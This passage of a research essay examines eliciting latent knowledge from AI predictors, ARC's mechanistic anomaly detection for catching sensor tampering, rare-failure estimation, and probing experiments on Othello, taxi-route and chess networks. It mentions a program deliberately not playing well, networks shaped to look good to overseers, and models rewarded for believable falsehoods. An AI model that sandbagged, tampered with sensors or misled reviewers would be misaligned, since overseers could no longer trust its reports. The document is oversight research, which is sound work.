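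Interpretationists can answer that such look-up networks are possible only in tiny worlds. With 40 actions instead of four, there are $3^{40}$ sequences, or about 12 billion billion, and no network could store a code for each. A network that forecasts long sequences correctly must use a more compact method. This is a good reason to take behaviour seriously as evidence, but the evidence is about what happens inside the network, which interpretationists say does not matter.

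Bennett and Hacker raise a related objection, that only whole animals can believe, guess or see. On their view, scientists who say that a brain does these things are describing a part with words that make sense only for the whole. Lee and Calder reply that a whole and its parts can share a property, as when a planet and its atoms both rotate. They also mention an older reply, that the parts of a mind can have simpler versions of the abilities they help to explain. Even if both replies failed, researchers could still ask whether the predictor's forecasts depend on states that match the vault, without saying that the predictor "knows" anything.

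### Files, rocks and unused charts

In *The accumulation of knowledge*, Flint (2021) looks for a definition of knowledge that doesn't start from minds or agents. He asks what it means, at the level of physics, for knowledge to accumulate in one region of a closed physical system.

He first considers resemblance. On an old sailing ship, we might find charts that look like the nearby coast and come to look more like it as the voyage goes on. But a computer could store the same chart as a file, and nobody would see a coastline in the physical arrangement of its memory.

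Mutual information measures how much the state of one thing reveals about the state of another. Defining knowledge as mutual information would cover the file, but it would also cover a rock. Light from the rock's surroundings affects its electrons, so the rock carries a great deal of information about those surroundings without knowing anything.

Flint argues in *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action* that we leave something out if we define the accumulation of knowledge only by whether it makes a system's actions fit their surroundings better. If a crew charts a coastline and the chart is destroyed before anyone uses it, the chart never affects what anyone does, but the crew still seems to have been accumulating knowledge as they drew it.

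The structural account can handle the file and the rock. A structural correspondence requires a mapping between the states and the coast, not a visual likeness, and the program that reads the file determines which mapping matters. Nothing reads the rock. The unused chart is a better counterexample, because nothing exploits its correspondence with the coast. It could count as a chart because sailors have relied on others drawn by the same methods, but then its status would depend on things far away from it, and Flint wanted a definition in terms of the physical system itself.

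This problem arises less often with trained networks, because a network's map has usually lowered its loss many times before anyone examines it. A definition of latent knowledge can therefore refer to training, as it did for the replay, and doesn't have to specify what would count as knowledge in a rock or a ship.

### Asking why the diamond appears

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), for which Christiano and colleagues wrote the original report, has tried to avoid asking what the predictor knows. Christiano's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) describes ARC's new approach, in which developers ask why the predictor forecasts footage of a diamond rather than whether it knows that the diamond is gone.

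The developers begin with scenes in which the diamond appears to stay in the vault and really does. The forecasts for these scenes have a very specific pattern, in which several cameras show the same diamond from consistent angles, frame after frame. The developers try to explain this pattern using the predictor's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and inputs. When the predictor also forecasts a diamond for a new plan, they check whether the same explanation applies. If it doesn't, they treat the plan as suspect.

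Suppose the predictor simulates physics. The normal explanation for the diamond appearing on camera is that the cameras pick up light from a stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the picture stays the same because the robber copied the diamond's appearance. Even a replica that was exact down to the atom would not fit the normal explanation. A diamond usually keeps its form because small disturbances can't shift its atoms, but the swap is a huge disturbance that happens to produce the same arrangement. Christiano suggests that we could define an action as not stealing the diamond if it left the diamond on camera for the normal reason.

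A real predictor may have many reasons for forecasting a diamond. In the simplest version, there are $N$ separate reasons, and reason $k$ accounts for an amount $p_k$ of the pattern in the training scenes. The developers don't know which reasons are bad ones, such as tampering, but they chose the scenes carefully and are confident that bad reasons make up at most a small share $\varepsilon$ of the total. A set $S$ could then be the full set of good reasons if

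$$\sum_{k \in S} p_k \ \ge\ (1-\varepsilon)\sum_{k=1}^{N} p_k.$$

The method flags a new plan if even one such set fails to explain why the diamond appears.

This can be too cautious, as it is for the look-up network. Each of its 60 codes accounts for one training sequence, or about 1.7 percent of them. If $\varepsilon$ is 2 percent, then for every code, some qualifying set leaves it out, so the method would flag every sequence, including those from training. In the tracker, each link between states contributes to well over 2 percent of the 81 possible forecasts, so no qualifying set can leave one out. The method therefore works best on networks that reuse mechanisms in many cases, as a network with a map does, but some experiments suggest that real networks rely on many separate rules.

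A worse problem arises when the AI system does something new and good. If nobody tried to rob the vault in the training scenes, a clever way of stopping a thief is also an abnormal reason for the diamond to appear on camera. ARC suggests adding a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. In the training scenes, the camera and the plate agree because the diamond is safe, and they agree for the same reason when a new defence stops a thief. If a thief tampers with both sensors, they agree because of the tampering.

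The method tells the two cases apart by looking for an explanation that accounts for the sensors' agreement in training and for each sensor's reading under the new plan, but for as little as possible of their agreement under the new plan. If a thief tampers with both sensors, the explanation can cover each act of tampering separately and leave the agreement unexplained. If the plan protects the diamond, it can't, because both readings depend on the diamond's safety, which the explanation already needs to account for the agreement in training. Christiano thought this was plausible for simple kinds of explanation, but set it aside until there was a better account of what an explanation is.

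Some experiments have tested simpler ways of detecting anomalies. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston and colleagues (2025) trained detectors to flag cases that differed substantially from a model's training environment. The detectors did very well on some tasks, but none worked across all the models and tasks.

### Estimating without sampling

ARC has since concentrated on what it means to explain a network's behaviour. One test of an explanation is whether people can use it to predict what a network will do without running it on examples. In a recent overview of ARC's research, one of its members calls an estimate *mechanistic* if it does not rely on the assumption that unseen cases resemble the ones already seen.

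The overview illustrates this with a question about whole numbers: what share of those up to $2^{30}$ have an even number of prime factors? Let $\lambda(i)$ be $+1$ if $i$ has an even number of prime factors and $-1$ if it has an odd number. Someone who checks $m$ numbers could estimate the average of $\lambda$ in two ways:

$$\text{sampling: } \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i\ \text{checked}} \lambda(i), \qquad \text{mechanistic: } \frac{1}{2^{30}}\sum_{i\ \text{checked}} \lambda(i).$$

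Suppose that of 1,000 numbers checked, 530 come out even and 470 odd, so the sum is 60. Sampling gives an average of 0.06, which implies that 53 percent of all the numbers are even in this sense. The mechanistic estimate starts by assuming that even and odd are equally likely and that the results are independent. It therefore expects the unchecked numbers to sum to zero, and the 60 extra evens raise the estimated average to only about 0.00000006. This is a better answer if the assumptions are right. If they are wrong, ARC expects there to be a reason, and someone who finds it can add it to the estimate.

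This matters for safety because a network may fail too rarely for tests to reveal it. Suppose a network does something catastrophic only when three internal units are all on. Each unit switches on when a weighted sum of its inputs is more than about 4.75 standard deviations above average, which happens once in a million inputs if the sums follow a bell curve. If the three are independent, the probability of failure is

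$$10^{-6} \times 10^{-6} \times 10^{-6} = 10^{-18}.$$

Testing a billion random inputs every second would take about 32 years, on average, to produce one failure. Someone who reads the three thresholds from the weights and knows how the inputs vary can calculate the failure rate immediately by multiplication.

But this answer assumes that the units are independent. If training has made all three respond to the same feature of the input, they switch on together, and the probability of failure is one in a million, a trillion times higher. An estimator without information about the shared feature would badly underestimate this probability. ARC calls such a regularity *structure*, and wants to find it and supply it to the estimator as advice.

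The *matching sampling principle* is the conjecture that, for any network design and any required precision, some mechanistic estimator does at least as well as sampling, on average over random weights. ARC has an algorithm that beats sampling on a simple kind of network with random weights and normally distributed inputs. The algorithm computes statistical summaries of the activations one layer at a time. But trained networks don't have random weights, and according to the overview, ARC doesn't yet fully understand even one non-trivial case of using structure as advice.

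ARC hopes to record structure while training is adding it, because extracting it from the finished network may be impossible. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that reading its code reveals, in practice, nothing more than running it would. With enough of the recorded structure, an estimator could predict how often a network will cause a catastrophe, and developers could train the network to lower that estimate. The estimator could still use samples to learn what kinds of input the network will receive from the world, because the world has not been shaped to look good to the network's overseers, as the network may have been.

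Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026. ARC's plan, as he describes it in *Returning to ARC*, is to find mechanistic explanations of how networks behave in training, use them to predict how the networks will behave elsewhere, and use those predictions to define a better loss. He thinks there is a 20 to 30 percent chance that existing alignment methods will stop working before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and he presents ARC's work as a backup in case they do.

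The plan assumes that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation and that such explanations are practical to find for neural networks. Christiano thinks the first assumption is very likely true, but he gives the second a less than even chance. He gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. Counting smaller benefits too, he estimates that the next few years of work might reduce the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20 percent to 19.6 percent. In reply to a comment, he says that ARC can't yet fully explain even the simplest networks.

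### Whether representation comes back

The plan doesn't need an estimator that reports what a network knows or wants. In the comments on *Returning to ARC*, Christiano discusses a chess program that sometimes decides not to play well. The estimator would never report that the program wasn't trying, but it would give the program a lower chance of winning those games. Similarly, people could ask how likely an investigation of some incident would be to find something horribly wrong.

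The SmartVault example was designed so that questions like that one would fail, because a good enough thief leaves nothing for an investigation to find. Christiano acknowledges this exception and would like to cover it by defining the presence of a diamond as the property that causes certain regularities in people's observations. He has ideas about why this should work but calls them "far from a complete story". The search for abnormal reasons, which was meant to handle such cases, is mostly on hold. The overview of ARC's research says that nobody has yet turned it into a precise mathematical conjecture.

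Detecting an abnormal reason doesn't by itself require a notion of representation. In the five-cell tracker, the network's current state normally determines which picture the last layer draws, but during a replay the replay signal does. A researcher could see that the picture had a different cause without knowing what the state or the signal stood for.

But the owner also wants to approve the new defence and reject the theft, and both are abnormal. ARC's proposal with two sensors separates them by finding whatever in the predictor made the camera and the pressure plate agree in training. That part of the computation would have to affect the two forecasts as the diamond's safety affects the two real sensors, and the forecasts would have to depend on it. These are very nearly the conditions for an exploited structural correspondence, so the proposal brings back representation without using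 the term.

The proposal still has an advantage over training a reporter on labelled examples, because nobody has to label the cases in which the sensors are wrong. Researchers can instead identify the relevant part of the predictor by what it does, much as the tracker's links identified the state for the cell behind the pillar. But this works only if the predictor has such a part. If it forecasts the camera and the plate by two unrelated sets of rules, there is no shared cause inside it to find, even if every forecast is correct.

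## Whether trained networks hold and use models of their domains

A trained network might make good forecasts with many unrelated rules instead of a single model of its domain. On the used-information view, each rule could still count as a small piece of knowledge, whereas strong structuralists would say the network has no map and so no knowledge. How often the two views disagree about real networks depends on which of these training tends to produce.

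A probe can show that a network's activations correspond to a domain, but not whether later processing responds to relations among those activations (causal sensitivity) or whether closer correspondence improves the network's performance (success relevance). Most experiments so far have tested only for correspondence.

### The Othello network

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 by 8 board. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A list of moves therefore determines the state of the board, but working out that state requires following a long series of flips.

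Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer language model on 20 million random games of Othello. It saw only lists of moves, never the board or the rules. After training, its top choice for the next move was illegal 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent before training. To check that the network wasn't looking up stored games, the researchers trained another one without games that began with one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate was only 0.02 percent.

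They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20 percent of the squares wrong. Probes with a hidden layer got only 1.7 percent wrong at the network's best layer, while the same kind of probe on an untrained network got at least 25 percent wrong.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that a linear probe gets up to 99.6 percent of squares right if it reads each disc as "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player about to move. A disc is black if it belongs to the mover on Black's turn or to the opponent on White's turn. Its color therefore depends on owner and turn as the lamp depends on its two switches, and a linear probe can't read the lamp from the switches alone. This would explain why the linear probes for black and white did badly.

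The probes show that the network's activations correspond to the board state. To test whether the network used this representation, Li and colleagues changed the activations until the probe decoded a board with one disc flipped. They then compared the network's top moves with the legal moves on the altered board, counting illegal moves it included and legal moves it missed as errors. The average number of errors fell from 2.68 without the change to 0.12 with it. On altered boards that no legal game could reach, it fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Nanda and colleagues got similar results by simply adding a "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations. When they erased a disc in the same way, the average fell from 2.73 to 0.02.

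This is strong evidence of causal sensitivity. Whether a move is legal depends on how several discs line up, so a network that finds the right moves for an altered board has to respond to combinations of squares. The unreachable boards strengthen the evidence, since no game in the training data could have contained them. The interventions are weaker evidence of success relevance. A network that plays by the altered board does worse in the real game, as expected, but changing one disc tests only a small departure from a perfect match with the real board. It also changes what is on a square but not the relations between squares.

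Later studies extended the evidence for correspondence. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. They reported up to 99 percent accuracy in what they call unsupervised grounding, and found that the models had learned very similar board features. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe can read the board even from a single-layer network. So a readable board doesn't require much computation, and it is weak evidence that the network plays through the game internally.

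### Places, dates and stories

Most language models learn from text about the real world, which nobody can specify as completely as a board game. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) ran the names of almost 40,000 places through Meta's Llama 2 models and trained linear probes to read each place's latitude and longitude. In the largest model, the probes explained 91 percent of the variation in location for places left out of their training data. For places within New York City, many of them obscure, they explained only 36 percent.

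A probe could also score well on a much cruder network. Suppose the model stored only which country each place is in, with a separate direction for each country. The probe could then use each country's latitude as the weight on that country's direction, just as a probe on the look-up network can use any labels as weights. The geography would come from the probe rather than the model.

To test for this, Gurnee and Tegmark left out one country at a time when they trained the probes. For each place, they measured error as the share of other places whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own prediction was. Random guessing gives 0.5. For the largest model, the error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when the country was left out. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction relative to the others, but not in the right location. One would expect this if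 the model has a map in its own coordinates and the probe has to learn how to convert them. However, Gurnee and Tegmark call the evidence weak, because the model could instead have features for larger regions that cross borders. They also found single neurons that track location or date, and experimented with changing them. Such experiments can show that a model uses a value, but not that it uses the relations between places.

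Andreas (2024), in *Language Models as World Models*, describes similar probes for situations in a text. In one task, the text gives instructions for pouring and mixing coloured liquids. A probe recovered the full state of about 75 percent of the beakers from the activations of small language models, but assuming that nothing ever changes already gives 63 percent. In text adventure games, the probe's figure was 95 to 97 percent. Andreas thinks the models probably keep the latest information the text gave about each object and what follows from it. He adds that this information affects what the models write, but it may be closer to a set of labels than to a map.

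The capital-city experiment by Merullo and colleagues is better evidence of causal sensitivity, because a single change to the activations worked for many countries, though not all. Williams notes that this kind of change failed less often for some other relations, such as turning verbs into the past tense. The experiment didn't vary how well the step between activations matched the relation in the world, so it didn't test success relevance.

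### Belief-state geometry

In all of these studies, researchers started from a human description of the domain and searched for it in the network. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) used a theory of optimal prediction to derive the pattern they should find, and then looked for it.

Their networks learned from sequences produced by hidden Markov models. Such a model is always in one of several hidden states. At each step it emits a symbol and moves to a new state, both with fixed probabilities. One of their examples endlessly repeats 0, 1 and a random bit. In state $S_0$ it emits 0 and moves to $S_1$. In $S_1$ it emits 1 and moves to $S_R$. In $S_R$ it emits 0 or 1 with equal probability and moves back to $S_0$.

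An observer who knows how the model works but sees only the symbols has to infer its current state. Her belief is a row $\eta$ of three probabilities, one for each state. For each symbol $x$, let $T^{(x)}$ be the matrix whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the probability that the model, when in state $i$, emits $x$ and moves to state $j$. After seeing $x$, her belief should be

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}},$$

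where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, so that the denominator is the probability of seeing $x$.

Suppose the observer initially assigns each state a probability of 1/3 and then sees a 1. It came either from $S_1$, with probability 1/3, or from $S_R$, with probability 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. The first is twice as likely, so the model is now in $S_R$ with probability 2/3 and in $S_0$ with probability 1/3. If the next symbol is 0, it came from $S_0$ with probability 1/3 or from $S_R$ with probability 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3. The model is then equally likely to be in $S_1$ or $S_0$.

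| Symbols seen | Belief ($S_0$, $S_1$, $S_R$) | Chance that the next symbol is 0 | Chance that the one after is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 0 | (1/3, 2/3, 0) | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1 | (1/3, 0, 2/3) | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1, 0 | (1/2, 1/2, 0) | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 0, 1 | (0, 0, 1) | 1/2 | 1 |

The observer gives the same forecast for the next symbol after "1, 0" as after "0, 1", but very different forecasts for the symbol after that. A network would distinguish the two sequences if it stored beliefs, but not if it stored only its next forecast.

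Each belief is also a point in a triangle, where each corner stands for certainty about one state. Shai and colleagues predicted that a trained network's activations would contain a copy of this arrangement of points. Their main test used another model with three states, for which the beliefs about its state form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales. They trained a four-layer transformer on the model's output and fitted a linear map from the transformer's 64-dimensional activations to the beliefs. The fit identified a plane on which the projected activations formed the predicted fractal.

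The fractal pattern emerged gradually during training. A map fitted to 20 percent of the inputs also worked for the other 80 percent. When the researchers shuffled which belief went with which input, the fractal disappeared and every activation landed near the middle of the triangle, so the fitting procedure alone did not create the pattern.

Another test used a model that emits two random bits and then a third bit, which is 1 if exactly one of the two was 1. An observer of this model can have 36 beliefs, many of which give the same forecast for the next symbol. If the network stored only forecasts, the distances between its states should match the distances between forecasts. Instead, they matched the distances between beliefs much better, with an $R^2$ (the share of variation explained) of 0.95 for beliefs and 0.31 for forecasts. The researchers found the whole arrangement only when they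 combined the activations from all the layers.

This is unusually good evidence of correspondence, because the theory left little freedom to choose a favorable description afterwards. The evidence that the networks use the correspondence is weaker. Loss fell during training as the match improved, as expected if the match is relevant to success, but many things about a network improve together during training. Shai and colleagues didn't distort the arrangement to see whether the forecasts got worse, or test whether the networks update beliefs by anything like the formula. They also mention a hand-built transformer that solves the 36-belief task perfectly without arranging the beliefs linearly, so the linear arrangement isn't necessary for success, although training produced it.

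The theory also suggests why the Othello network represents boards. In Othello, the board determines which moves can follow, so the beliefs of an observer who has seen every move are simply boards. But the beliefs in these experiments were about models with only three to five hidden states. A realistic board game has far more possible positions than a network has dimensions, so the network would have to store the arrangement in a compressed form. The theory doesn't yet predict what that form would leave out.

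### Many rules or one model

In 2024, researchers tried to reverse-engineer the Othello network. Their best guess was that it works out the board with a large collection of narrow rules, whereas a person reading a list of moves would start from the opening position and update the board after each one. For example, one neuron becomes active when a player has just placed a disc on A4 and there are already discs on B4 and C4. It pushes B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". The rule doesn't apply to the same pattern elsewhere on the board, and it is sometimes wrong, in which case later layers correct it. Hundreds of other neurons each respond to a few arrangements of discs that make one particular move legal. The researchers couldn't exclude a single compact method running alongside these rules.

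Nanda and colleagues had already found signs that the network doesn't always use its representation of the board to find legal moves. From about the middle of a game, it often has the legal moves right in an earlier layer than the one where a probe can read the whole board. Empty squares are more likely to be legal moves late in the game, so a shortcut may be enough. Yet when they altered the network's representation of the board late in the game, its moves still changed to match, with an average of 0.11 errors instead of 1.99. The network may have several ways of finding legal moves, or it may start with a rough guess and use the board to improve it.

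I think these findings weaken the structural view less than they first seem to. They show that the network computes the board by many separate rules, but it could still use the result as a map. The five-cell tracker also has a separate link for each step to the right, and each link works at only one place in the row. It is still a map because every sequence passes through the same five states and the forecast depends on them. The interventions suggest that the Othello network's square states have a similar role.

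A transformer may also have few other ways to compute the board. It has a fixed number of layers, and a layer can't use the board it computed for one move to compute the next. Nanda and colleagues point out that updating the board strictly one move at a time would take as many layers as there are moves. A collection of rules that look at many moves at once may be a reasonable way to compute the board under that limit.

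However, separate rules are likely to matter on unusual inputs. The tracker's links are correct wherever they apply, but rules that are right only on average may correct one another in typical games and fail together in an unusual one. Someone who looked only at typical games wouldn't notice the difference.

### Routes, orbits and illegal moves

Keyon Vafa and colleagues designed a test of this weakness in 2024 using taxi journeys in Manhattan. A network learns from lists of turns and then must produce a route between two intersections. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) repeats the test with twelve-layer transformers trained on shortest routes.

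The test compares two journeys that reach the same intersection with the same destination. The route taken so far no longer matters, so any continuation that works for one journey should also work for the other. The five-cell tracker would pass an equivalent test, and the look-up network would fail because it has a separate code for each sequence. Zhong and colleagues generated continuations after one journey and counted how many had a probability above 1 percent after the other.

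| Measure (percent) | Trained on the next turn | Trained on eight turns, with extra constraints | True map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid routes to the destination | 99.3 | 99.8 | 100 |
| Current intersection readable by a probe | 92.6 | 96.7 | 100 |
| Continuations accepted after both journeys | 10.8 | 14.3 | 100 |
| Routes that succeed despite random detours | 69.2 | 73.3 | 100 |

The network trained in the usual way produced almost perfect routes, and a linear probe could usually tell which intersection it had reached. But when the researchers compared two journeys, the network rejected after one most of the continuations it had produced after the other. When they forced a random legal turn with a probability of 1 percent at each step, only 69 percent of its routes succeeded. Some routes would have had no forced turn, so the network must have recovered in fewer than 69 percent of those that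 did.

These tests assess correspondence through the network's behaviour. They suggest that a probe for the current intersection can score well while the network lacks a consistent map of how intersections connect. Zhong and colleagues also trained networks to predict several turns ahead, which made their states for the same intersection and destination more alike. By itself, this training can also create false links. In a toy case with two paths, A to C to E and B to D to E, it strengthened a link from A to D that never occurred in the data, because both C and D lead to E. Extra constraints that tied each forecast to the states along the real route reduced such errors, but the table shows how far the best network still was from the true map.

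In a related test in 2025, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits. It learned to forecast the orbits well, and they then trained it a little further to output the forces on the planets. The forces didn't follow Newton's law of gravitation, and the law that best fit them differed between sets of solar systems. The network had apparently learned to predict orbits without learning the mechanics that produces them.

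Whether that means it had no world model depends on what counts as one. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell describes a spectrum of models that Andreas proposed, using the solar system as the example. A look-up table gives memorised answers. A map shows which planet is nearest to the sun, and an orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, also shows where the planets will be later. Only a simulator can show how Earth's orbit would change if the sun were 5 percent heavier. A network could have parts that correspond to the planets' positions, as an orrery does, but none that correspond to forces. The orbit experiment is therefore good evidence that the network had no Newtonian simulator, but much weaker evidence that it had no world model at all.

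In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) object that tests like the taxi one depend on an arbitrary threshold for what counts as an acceptable continuation, so they look for plain mistakes instead. They trained 24 chess networks of 86 million parameters each, using different data and training methods. The networks trained on the largest datasets predicted legal moves between 99.75 and 99.98 percent of the time in ordinary test games.

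A program then played White against each network, always choosing the legal move after which the network gave the highest probability to some illegal reply. A network is *sound* if it never replies illegally, and none of the 24 was. The program forced an illegal move in 97 percent of games against a network trained to predict the next move in 10 million random games. A similar network trained on 16 million human games made an illegal move in about 39 percent of games, but in 86 percent when the games began with 30 random moves by each player.

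Soundness is a demanding standard because a single illegal move fails the whole game. A network that made 70 replies, each with an independent 5 percent chance of being illegal, would fail in about 97 percent of games. So a network could fail almost every game and still be right about most positions, even under attack, but it couldn't have learned the rules of chess in their general form. Many of the networks also became unreliable as soon as a game passed 150 moves, the limit in their training data, although the rules don't change at that point.

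Balogh and Jelasity also doubt that the chess networks use the boards that probes can read. They compared the small change to the last layer's activations that would most improve the probe's reading with the one that would most improve the prediction of the next move. The two changes were almost at right angles in all the networks. They also had the program choose moves that made the probe's reading as bad as possible. These moves often led to fewer illegal replies than random moves did. In the networks trained on the largest datasets, at most 19 percent of the illegal replies to these moves would have been legal on the board that the probe read, so a misread board doesn't explain most of them.

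The researchers looked at different layers, which may explain why this seems to conflict with the Othello results. The chess probes read the last layer, by which point a network may already have selected its move. Li and colleagues got their best results by changing five layers, starting in the middle of the network, and the 36 beliefs in Shai and colleagues' experiment were not readable from the last layer. A chess network could use a representation of the board in its middle layers and still have an unused copy in its last layer. Balogh and Jelasity found that training networks to keep the board readable in the last layer didn't make them noticeably sounder, which would make sense if the networks use the board in earlier layers. Changing the representation of the board in the middle layers and watching the moves would test causal sensitivity more directly.

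The route and chess networks are also tiny compared with the language models in use in late 2026, and each learned from a single domain. They show that a network can predict almost perfectly with a poor model of its domain, but not how often this happens in larger networks. Larger models had more accurate maps in Gurnee and Tegmark's experiments, and the chess networks made fewer mistakes under attack when they were trained on more data.

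### What a patchy model supports

When a network's model is right in some places and wrong in others, the network may know about the places where the model is right, or it may have no knowledge and merely happen to get many cases right. The five-cell world shows that either can be true, depending on what is inside the network.

The scramble that swapped the tracker's first two states left 50 of its 81 forecasts correct, those where the diamond ends in cell 3, 4 or 5. A look-up network with correct codes for 50 sequences and blank pictures for the other 31 would get the same score. But the tracker's errors all have one cause, and someone who has found that cause can tell in advance which forecasts to trust. With the look-up network, a correct forecast for "right, stay, right, left" is no reason to expect a correct one for "right, right, stay, left".

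It seems reasonable to say that the damaged tracker has patchy knowledge, just as a person can know one side of a city and not the other. Structuralists can accept this, because they already treat correspondence as a matter of degree. The used-information view would attribute knowledge to the look-up network too. On the belief view, whether a network has knowledge also depends on coherence. If the routes a taxi network accepts from an intersection depend on how it got there, its failure is closer to inconsistency about where the streets go than to partial knowledge of the city.

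By this standard, there is a good case that the Othello network has patchy knowledge of the board, since its square states support correct moves even on impossible boards. The case is weaker for the taxi network, which gives good directions, but the tests haven't identified any part of the street plan that it treats consistently.

Even if the SmartVault's predictor has real knowledge, that knowledge might not be enough if it is patchy. If the predictor's map has a gap that makes a bad plan look good, the search for highly rated plans will tend to find that plan, much as the chess program finds positions where a network makes an illegal move. Accuracy on ordinary plans would therefore be weak evidence of accuracy on the plans the search selects, and a direct translator would repeat the map's errors.

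### Degrading the match by degrees

None of these experiments changes the correspondence step by step in a trained network and measures how much worse the network performs. That would be the most direct test of success relevance, and the Othello network is well suited to it.

Researchers already know which directions in its activations stand for the state of each square. They could read the state of one square and write it along the directions that belong to another, and vice versa, in every layer where the network uses the board. Later layers would then treat the wrong squares as neighbours. Let $A$ be the set of pairs of squares that touch on the real board, including diagonally, and let $\sigma$ be the rearrangement, so that the state of square $i$ ends up in the place for square $\sigma(i)$. The degree of match is the share of touching pairs that still touch:

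$$c(\sigma) = \frac{1}{|A|} \sum_{(i,j) \in A} \mathbf{1}\big[\sigma(i) \text{ touches } \sigma(j)\big].$$

An 8 by 8 board has 210 pairs of touching squares. Swapping two opposite corners breaks six of them, which leaves a match of about 97 percent. Swapping two interior squares that are far apart breaks 16 and leaves about 92 percent. Further swaps would lower the match in small steps. A fuller measure would also count longer lines, because Othello moves depend on them.

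If the network uses the correspondence, its moves should get worse as the match declines, and its errors should be moves that fit the board the rearranged states represent. If its moves barely changed, it would be choosing them in some other way.

Any large change might disrupt a network, so the test needs controls. Researchers could make changes of the same size along directions that carry no information about the board. They could also rotate the whole internal board by 180 degrees, which moves every square but keeps every line intact, so $c = 1$. If the network uses its internal board as a map, it should choose moves that are wrong for the real game but legal in a game rotated the same way. This is like Gładziejewski and Miłkowski's maze, which the experimenters rebuild to fit the rat's distorted map. If the network did badly in the rotated game too, the intervention would have damaged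 its processing and not just the match between its internal board and the game.

Researchers could repeat the test for different regions of the board and stages of the game. If rearranging the squares mattered a lot in the opening but little near the end, the network would be relying on its map early and on shortcuts later. The same method would work for the taxi network, by swapping the states for two intersections, and for the belief-state networks, by gradually distorting the fractal.

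If rearranging the map had no effect, researchers would have to check with a probe that the rearrangement had lasted through the later layers before concluding that the network wasn't using its map. Nanda and colleagues found that changing too few layers often fails to alter the Othello network's moves, perhaps because later layers recover the original board from information that the change didn't reach.

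## Whether the content is the world or what people say about it

Rearranging the squares inside the Othello network would show whether it relies on its internal board, but not what that board represents. This hardly matters in Othello, because a list of moves determines the position. Language models, however, learn from text about the world, and the text has its own structure. For example, writers mention Lyon alongside Paris more often than alongside Perth. A network could place French cities close together just by tracking which names occur together, and a probe for latitude and longitude would still find something like a map.

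Williams gives the example of colour. In 2021, Abdou and colleagues found that, within several language models, the activations for words like "violet", "turquoise" and "olive" differed from one another in roughly the way the colours do on a standard chart of colour perception. The models may have relied on the similarities among colours, or on patterns in how people use colour words. Those patterns also mirror the similarities among colours, so in the second case the match would be a side effect.

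A form of the human simulator problem also arises in the predictor itself. The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers wherever people can tell what happened. Similarly, text matches the world wherever its writers are right, so text can't easily distinguish a model of the world from a model of what people say about it. If the predictor represents only what people say, even a direct translator will repeat their mistakes.

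Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on text can't represent anything but text. They imagined an octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two islands, learns the patterns in the signals, and eventually answers in place of one of the islanders. It may reply sensibly to a message about coconuts, but it has no way to connect the word with coconuts. Williams thinks this goes too far. To imitate someone who is bad at geography, for instance, a model might start from the real capitals and then introduce errors. Goldstein and Levinstein also deny that training on next words prevents a model from representing the world. If they are right, we have to find out whether each network relies on representations of the world or of what people say about it.

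### When the capital moves

Suppose Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, and for a while hardly anyone hears about it. A language model trained before the move still completes "The capital city of Poland is" with "Warsaw". The model has failed if its task is to name the capital, but it has succeeded if its task is to predict the next word, because most people would still write "Warsaw". Williams uses this case to show that we can't say whether a correspondence explains a model's success until we know what counts as success.

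Williams settles this by looking at the model's training, as he did with the history of the frog that snaps at flies. In prediction training, the error depends on which word comes next. True continuations are often probable, but if a false continuation is more probable, training favours it. In training on human ratings, reviewers compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and training then uses that network's scores to adjust the model. Reviewers mark some answers down *because* they are false. Williams concludes that a model trained this way can have the task of giving true answers, while a model trained only on prediction has the task of giving probable ones.

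The argument is convincing for mistakes that reviewers notice. But a reviewer who hasn't heard about the move will prefer "Warsaw", so her opinion causes the reward. Williams could reply that reviewers' opinions usually depend on the facts, so the facts shape the training indirectly. But most writers also wrote "Warsaw" because it was the capital, so this reply would make truth the standard for prediction training too. Unlike a frog, which gets no food from swallowing a pellet, a model gets the full reward for giving a reviewer a believable falsehood.

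His argument can be extended to a third kind of training, which rewards a model when its answer passes a check that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Suppose a model sends parcels to the Polish government and is rewarded only when they arrive. After the government moves, parcels addressed to Warsaw don't arrive, whatever writers and reviewers believe. By Williams's criterion, the model's success now depends on where the government is, so an internal structure that training stabilised for this purpose should represent the government's location.

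This extension is an argument that still needs testing, and it has at least two weaknesses. First, training rewards passing the check, which may not require getting the facts right. A program can pass every test and still be wrong. The SmartVault's predictor also trains against footage, which nobody's opinion can change, yet it was still unclear whether its states represented the diamond or the picture. Second, a check covers only some subjects. Training on code gives no obvious reason to think that the model's states for Polish cities now represent something different.

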